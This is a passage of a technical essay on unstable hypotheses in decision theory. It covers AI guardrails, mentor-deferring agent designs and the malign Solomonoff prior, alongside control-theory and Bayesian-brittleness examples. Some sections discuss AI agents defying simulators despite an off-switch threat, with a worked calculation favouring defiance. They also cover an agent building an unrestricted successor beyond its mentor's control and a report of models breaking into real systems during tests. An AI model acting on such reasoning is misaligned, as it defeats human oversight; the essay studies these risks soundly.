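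Suppose acting always yields 0, while waiting loses 10 in the ordinary world, loses 10,000 under the favourable version of the hypothesis, and gains 10,000 under the unfavourable version. The advantage of acting over waiting is the same as before in every case. But the expected value of waiting now falls from +30.2 at *q* = 0.4 to −49.8 at *q* = 0.6, so a maxmin agent acts. The table adds a case in which each option accounts for half of the difference.

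| Which option carries the uncertainty | Worst case for acting | Worst case for waiting | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | −30.2 | 0 | Wait |
| Both equally | −15.1 | −24.9 | Act |
| Waiting | 0 | −49.8 | Act |

Robust control behaves the same way. With *q* = 0.50 and θ = 10,000, acting was worth −98 when it was the gamble. When waiting is the gamble, waiting is worth about −118 and the agent acts. Minimising regret gives the same answer in all three rows because regret depends only on differences between payoffs. Its recommendation can still change when someone adds an option.

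Maxmin is defensible when the agent knows which option is dangerous, because its recommendation can then respond to where the danger lies. A cautious sailor stays in harbour during a storm but leaves if the harbour is on fire. With many unstable hypotheses, the agent doesn't know which option is dangerous. A donor who pays for malaria nets may make things worse for everybody else if the world is overpopulated, but if it is underpopulated, the harm comes from withholding the money. Keeping the money has effects on the year 2300 that are no better understood than those of giving it away. Keeping it feels safer because people tend to measure gains and losses from the present state of affairs.

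The simulation hypothesis raises the same problem, since the simulators' motives determine whether it is more cautious to test the hypothesis or leave it untested. To use a worst-case rule, an agent first has to decide which futures are plausible and how bad each option would be in them, but the hypothesis's recommendations are unstable because they depend on those same details.

Worst-case reasoning is easier to justify when the agent has an option whose results barely depend on the disputed details, such as a trial with small stakes or, in some designs for cautious AI agents, handing the decision to a human. The agent then has to consider how much it would give up by taking that option. In the running example, an agent that always waits gives up 9.8 on average each time if *q* is really 0.50, and 49.8 if it is 0.60.

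## Caution in the design of AI agents

Some AI researchers have designed agents that reject an action, or hand the decision to a human, when a plausible theory predicts disaster. An AI agent may need this protection more than a person does, because it may take strange hypotheses more seriously. Designers who want an agent to learn about any environment can give it a prior that covers every world a computer could simulate. Some of those worlds contain simulators who want the agent to behave in a particular way.

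### Agents that may be in a simulation

An AI agent has better reasons than a person to suspect that it is in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that developers routinely test even simple agents in simulations that the agents cannot distinguish from real use.

How the agent should respond depends on what the simulation is for, as it does for people. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) contrasts two earlier views. Bostrom thought that an AI with modest goals might behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward. Hanson advised people who might be in a simulation to live more for today and care less about others.

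Habdank proposes to settle the question by teaching AI systems a story in which the simulators use human lives as training data and would end the world, and the AI with it, if humanity stopped producing useful data. An AI that believed this would have a selfish reason to protect people, and Habdank suggests experiments to test whether it would act on it. But if the AI came to believe instead that the simulators were studying how far it would go to finish a task, it would have a reason to disregard people.

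An agent might also defy simulators whose wishes it knew. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares belief in simulators to an off-switch that the agent cannot disable. This threat may not deter an agent that could achieve far more in the real world than in a simulation. Suppose defiance would lose the agent 1 unit of utility in a simulation but gain it 1,000 in the real world. If the agent is 99% confident that it is in a simulation, the expected gain from defiance is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about 9.

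Doubts about being in a simulation do not always lead to unstable advice. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. It found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

In such a test, an attack can do serious harm if the surroundings are real, while holding back only worsens the test result if they are simulated. If an attack gains 1 in a simulation and loses 1,000 in reality, the agent should hold back unless its credence that the surroundings are real is below about 0.1%. The attack remains harmful when the details of how the surroundings might be real change, so the hypothesis that they are real is stable.

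### Simulators in the Solomonoff prior

The best-known argument that a broad prior could mislead an agent concerns the Solomonoff prior, which covers every sequence of data that a computer program could print. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so adding one bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. To make a prediction, the agent keeps the programs whose output matches its observations so far and compares what they print next.

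In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu explains AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that beings inside some of these programs could manipulate the agent. Suppose the agent wants to predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the keyboard. The second takes far longer to run, but the prior depends only on length, and the second could be shorter because a universe may have simpler starting conditions than a room. A third program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. It may be short too if that universe has simple laws.

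Its inhabitants might realise that what they do affects the agent's predictions. They could simulate our world accurately until the agent faced an important decision, and then change what happened next to favour the choice they wanted. Xu guesses 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe that produces such beings. By the time the agent made an important decision, the programs that matched its observations would be at least a million bytes long, so these extra bytes would add little to their length.

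Xu argues that simulators with different aims may not cancel one another out, because weight falls so fast with program length that one simple universe could dominate a particular decision. In the running example, suppose one program contains simulators who reward acting and another contains simulators who punish it equally. If the first program is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight of the second, so *q* is 2/3 and the expected difference is +76.5. If it is one bit longer, *q* is 1/3 and the expected difference is −56.9.

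A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so each language has its own version of the Solomonoff prior. Two agents with the same evidence and goals could make opposite choices because their designers picked different languages.

It is unclear how much the malign prior argument matters in practice. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions that the argument needs. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enough computing power for a great many simulations, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight as important moments pass without interference, and the writer guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. No computer can apply the Solomonoff prior exactly,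 and nobody knows whether the argument carries over to approximations. The argument gives designers a reason to plan for such hypotheses, but it isn't evidence that any existing AI system acts on them.

### A Bayesian oracle

An agent might avoid disaster without finding out which hypothesis is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. If the guardrail averages the harm estimates from several hypotheses, one of which is true, it may overlook the true one when most of the others disagree with it. If it always uses the highest estimate, a far-fetched hypothesis can block every action.

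Their rule takes account of both how plausible a theory is and how much harm it predicts. Given data *D* and a proposed action *x*, the guardrail finds the theory τ with the highest value of

P(τ | *D*) × P(harm | *x*, τ, *D*).

It rejects the action if the harm probability under that theory is above a chosen threshold. The table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Product |
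|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Worrying | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Alarming | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average chance of harm is 0.051, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action at a threshold of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the worrying theory, under which the chance of harm is 0.30, and rejects the action.

This rule can be unstable too. If one percentage point of probability moved from the ordinary theory to the alarming one, the alarming theory's product would increase to 0.027. The guardrail's estimate of harm would then rise from 0.30 to 0.90, which would reverse the decision if the threshold were 0.5.

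The guardrail comes with a guarantee when the observations are independent draws from the same source. Once there is enough data, the true theory τ\* is the most probable one. Let τ̃ be the theory the guardrail picks. Its product is at least as large as the product for τ\*, but its probability is no larger. Its chance of harm must therefore be at least as large:

P(harm | *x*, τ\*, *D*) ≤ P(harm | *x*, τ̃, *D*).

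So if the guardrail's estimate is below the threshold, the true chance of harm is too. Bengio and colleagues do not work out how much data is enough. The guarantee also requires the agent to give the true theory a prior probability above zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. A very broad prior makes this more likely, but it also lets in the strange hypotheses that cause the trouble.

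An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its observations are not usually independent. The researchers prove a different bound for this case. The guardrail keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones, then uses the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the chance of harm.

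The researchers tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had some of ten possible features, and its average payout was the number of features it shared with a hidden list. The agent initially treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. A payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode, so the agent's preference for high payouts led it toward the most dangerous levers. The results cover 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each.

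With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The rule based on products was similarly cautious. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. With values in between, the guardrail sometimes did a little better than one that averaged the theories and sometimes a little worse.

A 95% guarantee in this experiment would need α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a strong guarantee probably lets the agent do very little. The risk threshold also matters. When it was 10% per pull, the agent often died even with a guardrail that used the true theory, because 25 pulls at that risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

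In the running example, suppose acting has a 0.1% chance of doing harm in the ordinary world and is certain to do harm under the unfavourable version. Even at *q* = 0.9, the product is 0.002 for the unfavourable version and about 0.001 for the ordinary world, so the guardrail rejects acting. This result hardly depends on *q*, but only because the guardrail does not count the 10,000 that acting might gain.

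*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail built from an AI system trained to explain data rather than pursue goals. The system would estimate the chance that another agent's proposed action does harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. The 2024 paper warns that an agent might learn to exploit errors in such estimates. It also warns that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. It suggests that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour.

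### Taking the worst of several world models

Two agent designs include a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by its credence in them and keeps the most probable ones until their combined credence exceeds a threshold β. It then applies maxmin to those models, choosing the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest.

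The running example has three models: the ordinary world and the two versions of the unstable hypothesis. The table shows what the agent would do if it could only act or wait.

| β | *q* = 0.47 | *q* = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Act | Act |
| 0.985 | Wait | Act |
| 0.995 | Wait | Wait |

At β = 0.95, the ordinary world is probable enough to meet the threshold alone, so the agent ignores the unstable hypothesis. At 0.995, the agent must include all three models, and the unfavourable version determines its choice. At 0.985, it must include the ordinary world and whichever version of the unstable hypothesis is more probable, so its choice flips when *q* crosses 0.50.

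The full agent can also defer to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. It samples a world model and a mentor model according to its credences, and calculates the mentor's value in that world. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

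The safety result concerns events that have never happened before and that a computer can check for within set limits on time and memory. For each such event, the agent has a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Observations cannot refute this model before the event happens. If β is high enough to keep the model on the list, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Designers therefore don't have to describe the catastrophe they want to prevent.

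The required β can be extremely high. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of the model in which the event is disastrous. If that weight is one in a million, guaranteeing that the chance is at most 1% requires a β of 0.99999999.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) gets a similar result without a worst-case rule. The paper's agent maximises expected reward under a version of the Solomonoff prior. Its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is a large number the designers choose.

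As the agent collects good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar situations are safe. In a new kind of situation it cannot rule out −*L*, and it has little to gain because its rewards are already near the top of the range. If there is a probability *p* that the reward will be −*L* from now on, the expected value of continuing is at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *pL* = 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*.

When the expected value of its best policy falls to −1 or below, the agent lets a mentor choose the next action. A probability of about 0.2% is enough to trigger this with *L* = 1,000, as is two in a million with *L* = 1,000,000. The design deliberately ensures that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can decide what the agent does, which is the feature that makes Pascal's mugging troubling.

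A cautious agent might never discover good strategies, so mentors also take over at random, with probability *t* to the power of −1/3 at step *t*. Each takeover lasts for a period that slowly lengthens as *t* grows. The share of time that mentors are in control shrinks, but the decline can be slow. Suppose each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before. After a million steps, there is a 1% chance per step that a mentor takes over, for about 230 steps, so mentors are still in control roughly 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, they are in control about 4% of the time.

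Ebtekar and Cohen measure performance by regret, defined here as how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. The number of steps, out of the first *T*, on which it falls short by more than a fixed margin grows only slightly faster than *T* to the power of 2/3. Ignoring constants, that is 10% of the first thousand steps and 1% of the first million. The constants matter, though, because the proof's bound on regret grows roughly with the square of *L*.

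The safety guarantee depends on K(*E*), the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event *E*. If *L* is at least 2 to the power of K(*E*) plus a constant, the agent will never cause *E* through its own choices before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit doubles the required *L*, so simple events are the easiest to guard against. A catastrophe that takes 20 more bits to recognise than another requires an *L* about a million times larger, which raises the limit on regret about a trillionfold.

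Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent drops improbable models once the others cover a share β of its credence, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent weights every model by its probability. Cohen and Hutter show only that their agent eventually catches up with one mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors and prove how quickly their agent catches up with the best of them.

Neither design tries to weigh the two versions of an unstable hypothesis fairly. A range of rewards from −*L* to 1 allows a huge loss but not a huge gain. If we cap the favourable version's gain in the running example at 10 and leave the unfavourable version's loss at 10,000, the expected difference at *q* = 0.50 falls from +9.8 to −90.1. Acting is then better only when *q* exceeds 0.95.

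If an action and its opposite are both unprecedented, the Golden Handcuffs agent may defer to its mentor regardless of what it thinks the simulators want. Its behaviour no longer flips when its beliefs about their motives change, but the mentor may know no more about the simulators than the agent does.

### What these agents give up

Both agents avoid new actions, whether good or bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot achieve a valuable result that requires more skill than any mentor has. More adventurous mentors might help, but the safety result allows the agent to repeat a catastrophe that a mentor has already caused. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

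Neither agent is ready to build. No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. Ebtekar and Cohen think it may be possible to adapt existing machine-learning methods to approximate their design, but say experiments are needed to see whether it can be safe enough without becoming too cautious to be useful.

Both designs also assume that a mentor can always take over. If nobody answers, the proofs no longer apply, and the agent must either follow a plan it distrusts or do nothing. Suppose an agent running a dam meets an unprecedented storm. Its own plan has a 10% chance of causing a flood with a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 10. If the agent hands over control and the operator answers in time, there is no loss, but if nobody answers, the gates stay shut and the loss is 50. The agent should hand over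 control only if the operator is more than 80% likely to answer in time.

The Golden Handcuffs agent never makes this comparison. It hands over control when the expected value of its own best policy is too low, even if handing over would be worse. Cohen and Hutter's agent estimates how well the mentor would do, so it may keep control when it expects the mentor to do badly. But it defers whenever its worst-case value is zero, whatever it expects from the mentor.

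The Bayesian guardrail has a similar problem if it rejects every available action. In the slot-machine experiment, the episode ended when this happened, but the storm would continue. A guardrail could treat doing nothing as another action and estimate its chance of harm. With an unstable hypothesis, one plausible theory might then predict harm from acting while another predicted harm from doing nothing, and the agent would need some other rule for choosing between the two options.

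### Attitudes fixed in advance

DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that designers cannot leave all such questions to wiser AI systems in the future. Some irreversible decisions that AI systems may face depend on philosophical views that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how to choose a prior, how to reason about being in a simulation, and how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of. The first systems people trust with these questions will start with some attitude towards them, which will shape the decisions of later systems. An AI system might share its developers' practical aims without starting with the attitudes they would accept after careful thought.

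Even a commitment to act wisely can lock an agent into its current principles. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted, but the AI defines wisdom partly by its current principles for choosing priors. If it later rejects those principles, the commitment still binds it to them.

The same could happen with *L*, β or the choice of mentors. An agent that could revise these settings would not be stuck with a mistake, but it might also reason its way into dropping its safeguards. It would need a standard for telling good revisions from bad ones, and DiGiovanni thinks it is still unclear what that standard should be.

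## First dispute: how often small errors in a model overturn the decision

People who disagree about how to treat unstable hypotheses often also disagree about how common such hypotheses are. If small errors in a model rarely reverse its recommendation, an agent can normally trust its best guess, and cases like the malaria nets are exceptions. If such reversals are common, best guesses are less reliable than they look, and the agent has more reason to leave comparisons open or to guard against the worst outcomes.

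Researchers also disagree about where the instability comes from. It can come from the world itself, when a slightly stronger push leads to a very different result, or only from the description, when two ways of writing down nearly the same beliefs give opposite answers. Engineers, statisticians and philosophers of climate science have all found striking examples, but other researchers have questioned how much these examples prove.

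### A controller with no margin for error

The standard theory of automatic control assumes that a system follows linear equations, that penalties grow with the square of the deviation from the target, and that noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Engineers can calculate the optimal controller for this linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem exactly. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that this controller can fail when the real system differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount.

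His example has two variables, and the controller can measure only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + *w*

dx₂/dt = x₂ + *m* × *u* + *w*

measurement = x₁ + *v*.

Here *u* is the controller's push, *w* is a random disturbance and *v* is measurement noise. Without control, x₁ and x₂ both grow without limit. The designer assumes that *m* = 1, but a motor that pushes 1% harder than expected has *m* = 1.01. The controller minimises the long-run average of *q*(x₁ + x₂)² + *u*². In this example *q* is the weight on deviations from the target, not a credence. The strength of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise is σ.

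The optimal controller estimates both variables and pushes against their sum with strength *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). It corrects each estimate by *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the difference between the actual and the predicted measurement. Doyle showed that the system can settle down only if both of these expressions are positive:

*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* and 1 − (*m* − 1)*df*.

If *q* and σ are both 60, then *f* and *d* are both 10, and the second expression is 1 − 100(*m* − 1). It becomes negative when *m* rises above 1.01, so a motor even slightly stronger than that makes the deviations grow without limit. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the table uses the full stability test.

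| *q* and σ | *f* and *d* | Values of *m* for which the system is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 0.924 to 1.063 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 9,996 | 102 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

Increasing *q* and σ further brings the upper limit arbitrarily close to 1, so the theory guarantees no margin. The fragility is in the physical system, because a real motor would lose control. It also depends on what the controller can measure. A controller that measured both variables without noise would remain stable for any *m* above one half.

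### What a safety margin costs

Doyle suggested designing the controller as if the system were noisier than it is, so that it relies more on its measurements and less on its model. This works if the disturbance enters only through x₂. With *q* = 1, raising the assumed σ from 1 to a million raises the upper limit on *m* from about 1.08 to about 6. But in Doyle's own example the disturbance enters through both variables, and raising σ lowers the upper limit. This advice is therefore unstable too, because whether it helps or harms depends on how the disturbance enters.

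Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a digital version of the example. The optimal controller has an average cost of about 137,300 and is stable for *m* between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller through repeated trials without needing the system's equations. Its average cost was 8.3% higher than the optimum and it was stable for *m* between 0.9633 and 1.0109, so learning from experience did not remove the problem. When they randomly varied the strength of the push during training, the margin widened and the average cost rose. A designer can widen the margin this way, but has to decide how much performance to give up for it.

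Other results are more encouraging for people who act on their best guess. Control engineers use "certainty equivalence" to mean estimating a model from data and then designing the controller as if the estimate were exactly right. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that, when the error in the model is small enough, the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter. The proof is consistent with Doyle's example because what counts as "small enough" depends on the system, and some systems tolerate almost no error.

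Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, calculated how severe this can be. In their variant of Doyle's example, one number, σ, sets both the measurement noise and the penalty for pushing. The extra cost is about half the squared error multiplied by a coefficient of roughly 2,048/σ^1.5. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the coefficient rises a thousandfold, so the engineer needs about a thousand times as much data to keep the extra cost the same. The optimal controller's cost hardly changes, so an engineer who checked only that cost would miss the problem.

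Lee and colleagues also found a lower limit on the extra cost of any learning method, for the worst system close to the true one. With plenty of data, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is only twice this limit. So even where the decision is very sensitive to the model, no other use of the same data could do much better than acting on the best guess. Choosing experiments that measure the quantities to which the cost is most sensitive would help. This applies Lewis's advice about fragile credences to engineering.

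This defence of the best guess assumes that one of the models under consideration is right. Lee and colleagues describe an engineer who fixes one number in the model at 1 + ε instead of the correct value, 1, and estimates the rest. Even with unlimited data, the extra cost is proportional to ε² times the same enormous coefficient. They call their example contrived, with no immediate physical application, but note that similar problems occur in systems that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. Controllers of this general kind are widely used, so Doyle's result is a better reason to test each design for fragility than to distrust them all.

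### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Statisticians worry that two people with almost identical models could see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, begin with a case where this doesn't happen. A bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten tosses. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it is the unfair coin is 1/(1 + 101/1,024), or about 0.91. Now the person wrongly thinks the bag holds 100 coins, and the "fair" coins actually land tails 51% of the time. The person still calculates about 0.91, and the correct probability is about 0.93.

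Their second example has continuous outcomes. An agent wants to estimate the average of some quantity that lies between 0 and 1, and has a single measurement of 0.5. Its model, *a*, is a family of curves, one for each value of θ between 0 and 1:

(1 − θ)(1 + 1/θ)(1 − *x*)^(1/θ) + θ(1 + 1/(1 − θ))*x*^(1/(1 − θ)).

Most of the probability is near *x* = 0 when θ is close to 0, and near *x* = 1 when θ is close to 1. The agent starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. By symmetry, its estimate of the average is 0.5 both before and after the measurement.

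Model *b* is the same as model *a* except in a narrow gap around 0.5. Inside the gap, every curve with θ below 0.999 is a billion times lower than in model *a*. If the gap is 0.001 wide, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by less than 0.001, whatever the value of θ. But if a measurement of 0.5 is precise enough to place the result inside the gap, model *b* gives an estimate of about 0.998.

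This happens because the gap makes values of θ below 0.999 explain the measurement far worse than higher values do. Values of at least 0.999 have a prior probability of only 0.001, and their curves have an average height of about 0.0005 at 0.5. Multiplying these gives a combined weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷. All the other values together would have a weight of about 0.42 without the gap, but the gap reduces this to 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The odds are therefore more than 1,000 to 1 that θ is at least 0.999. A third model, *c*, which has the gap in every curve except those for θ near 0, gives an estimate close to 0.

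If the agent in the running example used this estimate as its *q*, the expected difference between acting and waiting would be +9.8 under model *a*, about +209 under model *b* and about −190 under model *c*. Owhadi and colleagues proved that almost any standard model with continuous outcomes has such neighbours. No matter how small the permitted change to the model or how many observations there are, if the data are precise enough, some neighbours give an estimate at least as high as the original model's highest possible value, and others give one at least as low as its lowest.

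### Models built around the data

One objection is that nobody would believe model *b*. Its gap has to be exactly where the measurement falls, and an analyst who chose the position in advance would be right less than once in a thousand times. The measurement is also more than 800,000 times as likely under model *a* as under *b* or *c*, so an agent that gave the three models equal credence beforehand would end up with nearly all its credence in *a*, and its estimate would stay at 0.5.

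This is a good answer for an agent that averages over its models, as the defenders of the best guess recommend, but not for one that considers every nearby model without weighting them. Such an agent's *q* would range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after a single measurement. It could then either act or wait under maximality, and would always have to wait under maxmin.

Owhadi and colleagues answer that, when analysts test a conclusion against a whole class of priors, the worst prior always depends on the data. Rejecting model *b* for this reason would mean rejecting that kind of test. They also try excluding models that make the data too improbable. In their example, the agent estimates the chance that a quantity between 0 and 1 is above 0.75, knowing only that its average should be about 0.375. Before seeing any data, the agent can justify an estimate of at most 0.5.

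| How far a model's probability for the data may differ from a reference | Highest estimate after the data |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.50 |
| By a factor of 2 | 0.80 |
| By a factor of 10 | 0.99 |

In the first row, every model gives the data the same probability, so nothing can overturn the agent's conclusions, but the agent also learns nothing. It can learn only if some models predict the data better than others, and those differences also let a carefully chosen prior raise the estimate. More data can increase this effect. If each observation's probability may differ from the reference by 1%, the highest estimate is 0.88 after 100 observations and nearly 1 after 1,000.

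These results show that an agent can't make its conclusions safe by requiring its model to be close to the truth unless it also specifies what "close" means. The figures describe the worst prior in a class, so they don't show that statisticians often reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Owhadi and colleagues say that worst-case limits are not the only way to measure robustness.

### What counts as a small change

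Owhadi and colleagues mostly measure closeness in two ways. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two models' probabilities for any event. Under the Prokhorov metric, two models are also close if shifting one's outcomes slightly makes it similar to the other. A tiny gap barely changes either distance, because it hardly affects the probability of anything except a measurement that falls inside it.

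Relative entropy, the measure used in robust control, penalises a model for making likely outcomes very unlikely, but it does not exclude model *b*. The gap is so narrow that the relative entropy between *a* and *b* is at most about 0.015 in either direction for any θ, and it shrinks further with the gap. In a longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) give three other reasons to doubt that relative entropy solves the problem. Data recorded to a limited number of digits cannot establish that two models are close in relative entropy. Relative entropy is also infinite for many pairs of models used for physical systems. And earlier work suggests that, even with this measure, sensitivity to the prior grows without limit as data accumulate.

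The number of possible outcomes also matters, because Bayesian conclusions are robust when there are only finitely many, as with the coins. The running example has three possible payoffs from acting, so this kind of brittleness does not explain its instability. The agent's beliefs there are robust, since a small change in its model moves *q* only slightly, but the stakes are large enough for that shift to reverse the decision.

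### Two repairs

The statisticians James Watson and Chris Holmes proposed in 2016 that analysts should test the decision itself. The agent starts with its beliefs after seeing the data, considers every probability distribution within a chosen relative entropy of them, and finds the worst expected loss for each option. Because these distributions surround the final beliefs, no hidden gap in the original model can become important when the data arrive.

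In the running example with *q* = 0.50, acting has a negative worst-case value once the ball's radius exceeds about 0.000024, which confirms that the advice is fragile. The test also shows how much is at stake. At ten times that radius, the worst-case value of acting is about −21. That loss is about twice the ordinary gain of 9.8, but much smaller than the loss of 190 the agent would face if it were sure of the unfavourable version.

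In 2019, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson published a different repair, which they call coarsening. The agent calculates how probable each hypothesis makes data *similar* to those observed, rather than the exact data as in standard Bayesian inference. For models *a* and *b*, the agent might use the probability of a measurement within 0.01 of 0.5. The gap removes only about a twentieth of that probability, so both models give an estimate of about 0.5.

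When similarity means low relative entropy, the agent can approximate coarsening by raising the likelihood of *n* observations to the power *c*/(*c* + *n*), choosing *c* according to how far it trusts its model. Suppose 1,000 observations are each 1% more likely under the unfavourable version of a hypothesis than under the favourable one. Standard inference multiplies the odds on the unfavourable version by about 21,000. With *c* = 100, coarsening multiplies them by only about 2.5, and more data of the same kind could never raise that factor above about 2.7.

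This resembles shrinking a noisy estimate, because it limits how far unreliable evidence can move the agent from its prior. As with shrinkage, the agent discards good evidence if the model is exactly right, and it has to choose *c* without knowing how wrong the model is. Owhadi and colleagues point out that where Bayesian methods have succeeded, people have often had a separate way to check their performance. Someone estimating the effects of bed nets on the distant future has no such check, so they can't show that either the brittle method or the repaired one works there.

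### The hawkmoth effect

In the butterfly effect, tiny errors in a system's starting conditions grow until they ruin a forecast. Weather forecasters deal with this by running their model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this method fails if the model's equations are slightly wrong. They call this problem the hawkmoth effect.

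They imagine a pond whose fish population changes every week. Let *r* be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A student models next week's value as 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true value is 90% of this plus 10% of (16/5)*r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³). The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. But under the student's equation, small differences roughly double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to about 0.64 in seven more weeks.

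Frigg and colleagues ran both equations from the same 1,024 starting points and sorted the results into 32 equal ranges. After two and four weeks the two forecasts overlapped fairly well, but after eight they hardly overlapped. The student was confident about outcomes that did not happen and had almost ruled out the one that did. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 2,048 randomly chosen sets of starting points. After eight weeks, the forecasts broadly agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the first example.

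The student then opens a casino and takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, a range at which his forecasts still look good. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and repeatedly bet a tenth of their money. Each bets only on outcomes to which the student assigns a probability in a particular band, and none knows anything the student doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their starting money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and tried all 2,048 sets of starting points, most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted more than 40.

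The casino does so badly partly because its odds depend on the probability of each range. Suppose the student gives one of the 32 ranges a probability of 1/256 when the true figure is 1/32. The casino pays £256 on a winning £1 bet, so a gambler who bets on that range can expect £8 back for every £1. The same error might not matter to a fishery that only needs to know whether the pond will be more than half full.

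### How common the effect is

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors accept that errors in a model's structure sometimes ruin a forecast faster than the butterfly effect does, but they deny that anyone has shown this to be common. They think that nothing resembling a hawkmoth effect threatens the kind of forecasts weather services make, and that the fish pond example and the mathematical arguments for the effect both rest on misunderstandings.

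The mathematical argument concerns structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Most two-dimensional systems that change continuously are stable, but such systems cannot be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that in a more general class, some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume their models are unstable until they can show otherwise. They also assume that probability forecasts from such models drift apart. They present this as plausible but admit that they know of no rigorous proof.

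Smale's result shows that some systems are like this, but not how many, or whether the climate is one of them. Structural stability also concerns a system's behaviour over unlimited time, while a forecaster may care only about next week. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) restate the claim conditionally, saying that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit in principle how well it can supply probabilities for decisions. This is easier to defend than the 2014 claim that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model, but it leaves open how often the condition holds.

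Weather forecasters can partly settle the matter by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened. This shows them how many days ahead their probabilities are reliable, without their having to prove anything about stability. Nobody can check a forecast of the year 2300 this way. The hawkmoth effect therefore gives some support to people who distrust exact probabilities about the distant future, though mainly because the error it describes would go unnoticed there. It gives no reason to think the error favours acting or waiting.

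### Hurricane models that disagree

Insurers have to set prices using hurricane models that give different answers. An insurer could average the answers, but the average depends on how much weight each model gets, and the models may share mistakes. Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg suggested in 2021 that the range of estimates an insurer considers should depend on what is at stake.

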